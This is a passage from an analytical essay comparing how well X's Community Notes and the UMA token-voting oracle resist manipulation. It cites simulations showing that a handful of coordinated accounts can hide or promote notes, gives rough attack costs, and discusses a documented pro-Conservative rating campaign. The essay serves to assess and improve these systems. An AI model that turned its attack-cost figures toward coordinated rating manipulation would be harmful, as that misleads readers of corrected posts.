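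X tries to exclude unreliable raters by ignoring those whose ratings match the final outcome less than two-thirds of the time. In the simulation, this filter worked against small groups of bad raters but not larger ones, because the larger groups had changed the outcomes the filter compared their ratings with. UMA's slashing has the same flaw, since it also judges voters against an outcome they can change.

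These results depend on the simplifying assumptions that raters' views fit on a single scale and that dishonest raters follow a fixed rule. They also predate some of X's defences. Five percent of X's 1.3 million raters is 65,000 accounts, and the phone lines alone for that many would cost nearly $200,000 a month.

Someone who wants to hide one particular note needs far fewer accounts. Laprevotte simulated attacks on a reconstruction of the core algorithm, with 10,000 unpublished notes to promote and 10,000 published notes to hide. The attacker used accounts with an existing rating history.

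| Attacker's accounts | Unpublished notes pushed over the threshold | Published notes pushed below it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 24.4% |
| Up to 5 | 4.0% | 66.4% |
| Up to 10 | 18.3% | 82.9% |
| Up to 20 | 66.5% | 92.6% |

Hiding a note is easier partly because published notes tend to score close to the threshold. Their median quality in the reconstruction was about 0.42, so a small drop is enough to hide a typical note. UMA's 65% threshold creates a similar imbalance. The percentages are rough because the simulation again covers only the core algorithm, and the reconstruction approved only about 60% of the notes that X's core algorithm had published.

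X's newer defences do less against this kind of attack. The check on solicited ratings can stop X from showing a doubtful note, but Selvam and colleagues don't describe it as restoring a note that attackers have voted down. In an announcement quoted by Social Media Today, X likewise promises that an improved system for detecting coordination will stop suspicious ratings from helping a note to be published.

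Notes near the threshold can also depend on a few very active people. Nudo and colleagues found that about 20% of raters give 80% of the ratings, and that the most active tend to be the most partisan. When they reran X's algorithm without the ten most active raters, 4,587 of 152,565 published notes (3%) lost their published status. Those ten people may have been honest. The test rescored old notes, which X would normally leave alone, so it exaggerates what ten people could change on the live site.

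### Evidence of real coordination

Notes often disappear without any sign of an attack. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 43,782 notes that X had displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024, and found that X later stopped displaying 30.2% of them. Once a note appeared, raters who usually agreed with its author became more supportive and those who usually disagreed became more hostile. Ordinary partisans who see a note they dislike can therefore produce much the same pattern of ratings as an organised group.

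The best-documented case of coordination comes from the 2024 British election. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* identified five accounts that protected posts by the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and other Conservatives. The accounts repeatedly wrote that no note was needed, sometimes in identical words, and rated 97% of the corrective notes on those posts unhelpful. Two were active almost exclusively during the election. Notes on 84 posts disappeared more often than usual, though the group didn't succeed every time and some of its objections were correct.

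Identical wording is strong evidence that the accounts worked together, but it is harder to show how many notes disappeared because of them. Chuai and colleagues found that notes on political posts and on posts by influential users are more likely to disappear anyway. Indicator could not establish who ran the accounts.

Other attempts were more open. The Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* found a channel on the messaging app Telegram that asked subscribers to vote down a note on a post by the channel's owner. *Block Community Notes We Don't Like* (2024), in the conservative magazine The Federalist, accused volunteers for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign of organising ratings on Discord, but conceded that their efforts were largely ineffective. Public appeals like these tend to recruit people from one side, and the bridging algorithm discounts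 one-sided support.

The risk could be greater in countries where governments or parties already run large networks of fake accounts. In March 2026, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, issued an opinion, *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, advising the company to leave such countries out at first. Meta's reply, *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, promises to consider the Board's criteria before the programme expands abroad.

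### How accurate the published notes are

Several studies suggest that the notes are usually accurate. Laprevotte cites one in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about Covid-19 vaccines correct. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) summarises research which found that small, diverse groups can identify misinformation about as precisely as professional fact-checkers. The raters risked no money in either case, so crowds can judge accurately without financial stakes.

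The vaccine result may not extend to other subjects. Good medical sources are easy to find, and many notes borrow from professional fact-checks. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) argues that volunteers are less able to check claims that require new research, such as interviews with witnesses. The vaccine study also predates AI note writers, which X has allowed since July 2025. By May 2026, eight of them wrote half of all visible notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. Human contributors still rate the notes.

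Contributors also seem to like the notes X publishes. When X showed notes to contributors at random, about 91% of their "helpful" or "not helpful" ratings on published notes were "helpful", by Laprevotte's count. These ratings are a fairer sample than the ones people volunteer, but they still measure opinion rather than accuracy.

The accuracy of published notes is weak evidence about the corrections that never appear. X published 91,670 (about 11%) of the 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. Truong and colleagues cite an earlier investigation which found that 74% of misleading posts with an accurate note never displayed it. Augenstein and colleagues add that notes on contentious political subjects rarely reach consensus, even when the facts are clear.

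Successfully hiding a true note would not lower the accuracy rate, because the rate covers only published notes. But every bet settled through UMA must have a winner, so a false verdict stays on the record, where an auditor can find it.

### What an attacker has to buy

An attacker needs different things to manipulate each system. The table compares Community Notes with the earlier example of a UMA vote in which holders have staked $20 million of tokens.

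| | UMA | Community Notes |
|---|---|---|
| What gives an attacker influence | Tokens, or holders who will sell their votes | Eligible accounts with rating histories that appear to disagree |
| Cost of forcing a false answer | $13 million of tokens | About $30 for a susceptible note in the core algorithm, or about $3,000 if X asks 1% of contributors |
| Resources needed to block a true answer | Slightly more than $7 million of tokens | In simulations, often five accounts or fewer |
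| What she has left afterwards | The tokens, which may have lost value | The accounts, unless X suspends them |
| Possible gain | Winnings on bets, up to the open interest | Influence over readers, with no payout |

The gap between $13 million and $30 is partly misleading. An attacker on UMA could resell her tokens afterwards or, in theory, bribe other holders for about $18,600. The $30 figure applies only to the notes easiest to promote. For a particular note in the lower half, there is about a 90% chance that an attacker would need at least ten ratings.

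Even so, money is a much smaller obstacle on Community Notes, where time and the risk of detection matter more. An attacker can use tokens within days of buying them, whereas a new X account must wait six months to become eligible. Tokens also work as well in the tenth attack as in the first, but accounts that vote together leave more evidence of coordination in X's records each time. The risk of detection per note is therefore higher in a long campaign than in a single attack.

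Wealth also gives an attacker less of an advantage on Community Notes than on UMA. Many campaigns could afford a thousand phone lines at $3,000 a month, but the attacker must also make a thousand accounts behave like independent people. Unlike UMA, X has to judge whether its accounts belong to different people, and a phone number is weak proof of that.

### Whether stakes would improve Community Notes

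*Contributor scores*, a page of Community Notes' documentation, explains that X gives more weight to raters who are good at identifying notes that different sides will find helpful. A rater has no money at stake, but she loses influence if she often disagrees with the outcome, even when she is right.

Suppose X required a $10 deposit with every rating and divided the deposits of raters who disagreed with the final result among the others. An attacker rating a false note from ten accounts would have to deposit $100. She would lose it only if the attack failed. If X published the note, she would get her money back along with a share of the honest raters' deposits. The five accounts in the British case would have needed $4,200 to rate one note on each of the 84 posts, a small sum for a national campaign, and would have recovered their deposits on every note they hid.

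Honest volunteers would feel the cost more. Most contributors rate only a few notes, and many would probably stop rather than risk $10 on a stranger's correction. The deposit would be hardest on people with little money. It could also endanger contributors under repressive governments, because a payment can reveal who they are. The Oversight Board wants Meta to show that it can protect contributors' privacy before launching Community Notes in such countries.

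Losing these people could make the algorithm work less well, because it needs raters on both sides. In the earlier example, ten "helpful" ratings from each side gave a note a quality of 0.46. If the deposit put off more people on one side, and the 20 "helpful" ratings came from 18 people on side A and two on side B, the quality would be 0.36 and X would not show the note. Giving more weight to larger deposits would make the problem worse, since a rich person with an account on each side could create most of the apparent agreement alone.

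Slashing also requires a correct answer, and Community Notes rarely produces one. In the data that Selvam and colleagues used, 88% of notes still had the status "needs more ratings", so there would be no result to settle most deposits. Nearly a third of the published notes that Chuai and colleagues studied later disappeared, and X would have to decide whether to punish the people who supported such a note or the people who opposed it. Raters also judge whether a note is helpful, and someone can reasonably call an accurate note unhelpful if it misses the point of the post.

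X could ask professional fact-checkers to decide who loses a deposit, much as Liu and colleagues add an outside reviewer to UMA's vote. But if fact-checkers had to judge every note, X could publish their conclusions directly and wouldn't need deposits. If they checked a random 1% of notes, a dishonest rater with $10 at risk would expect to lose only 10 cents. Raising the expected loss to $10 would require a $1,000 deposit, which would exclude nearly everyone except the wealthy and well-funded campaigns.

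Small rewards would exclude fewer people than deposits. X could include some notes that fact-checkers have already assessed among those it asks contributors to rate, and pay a bonus for judging their accuracy correctly. Payments of this kind made people judge headlines more accurately in experiments by Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues. An attacker could collect the bonuses by rating the test notes honestly and still lie about the note she cared about, so X would have to keep her from recognising the test notes.
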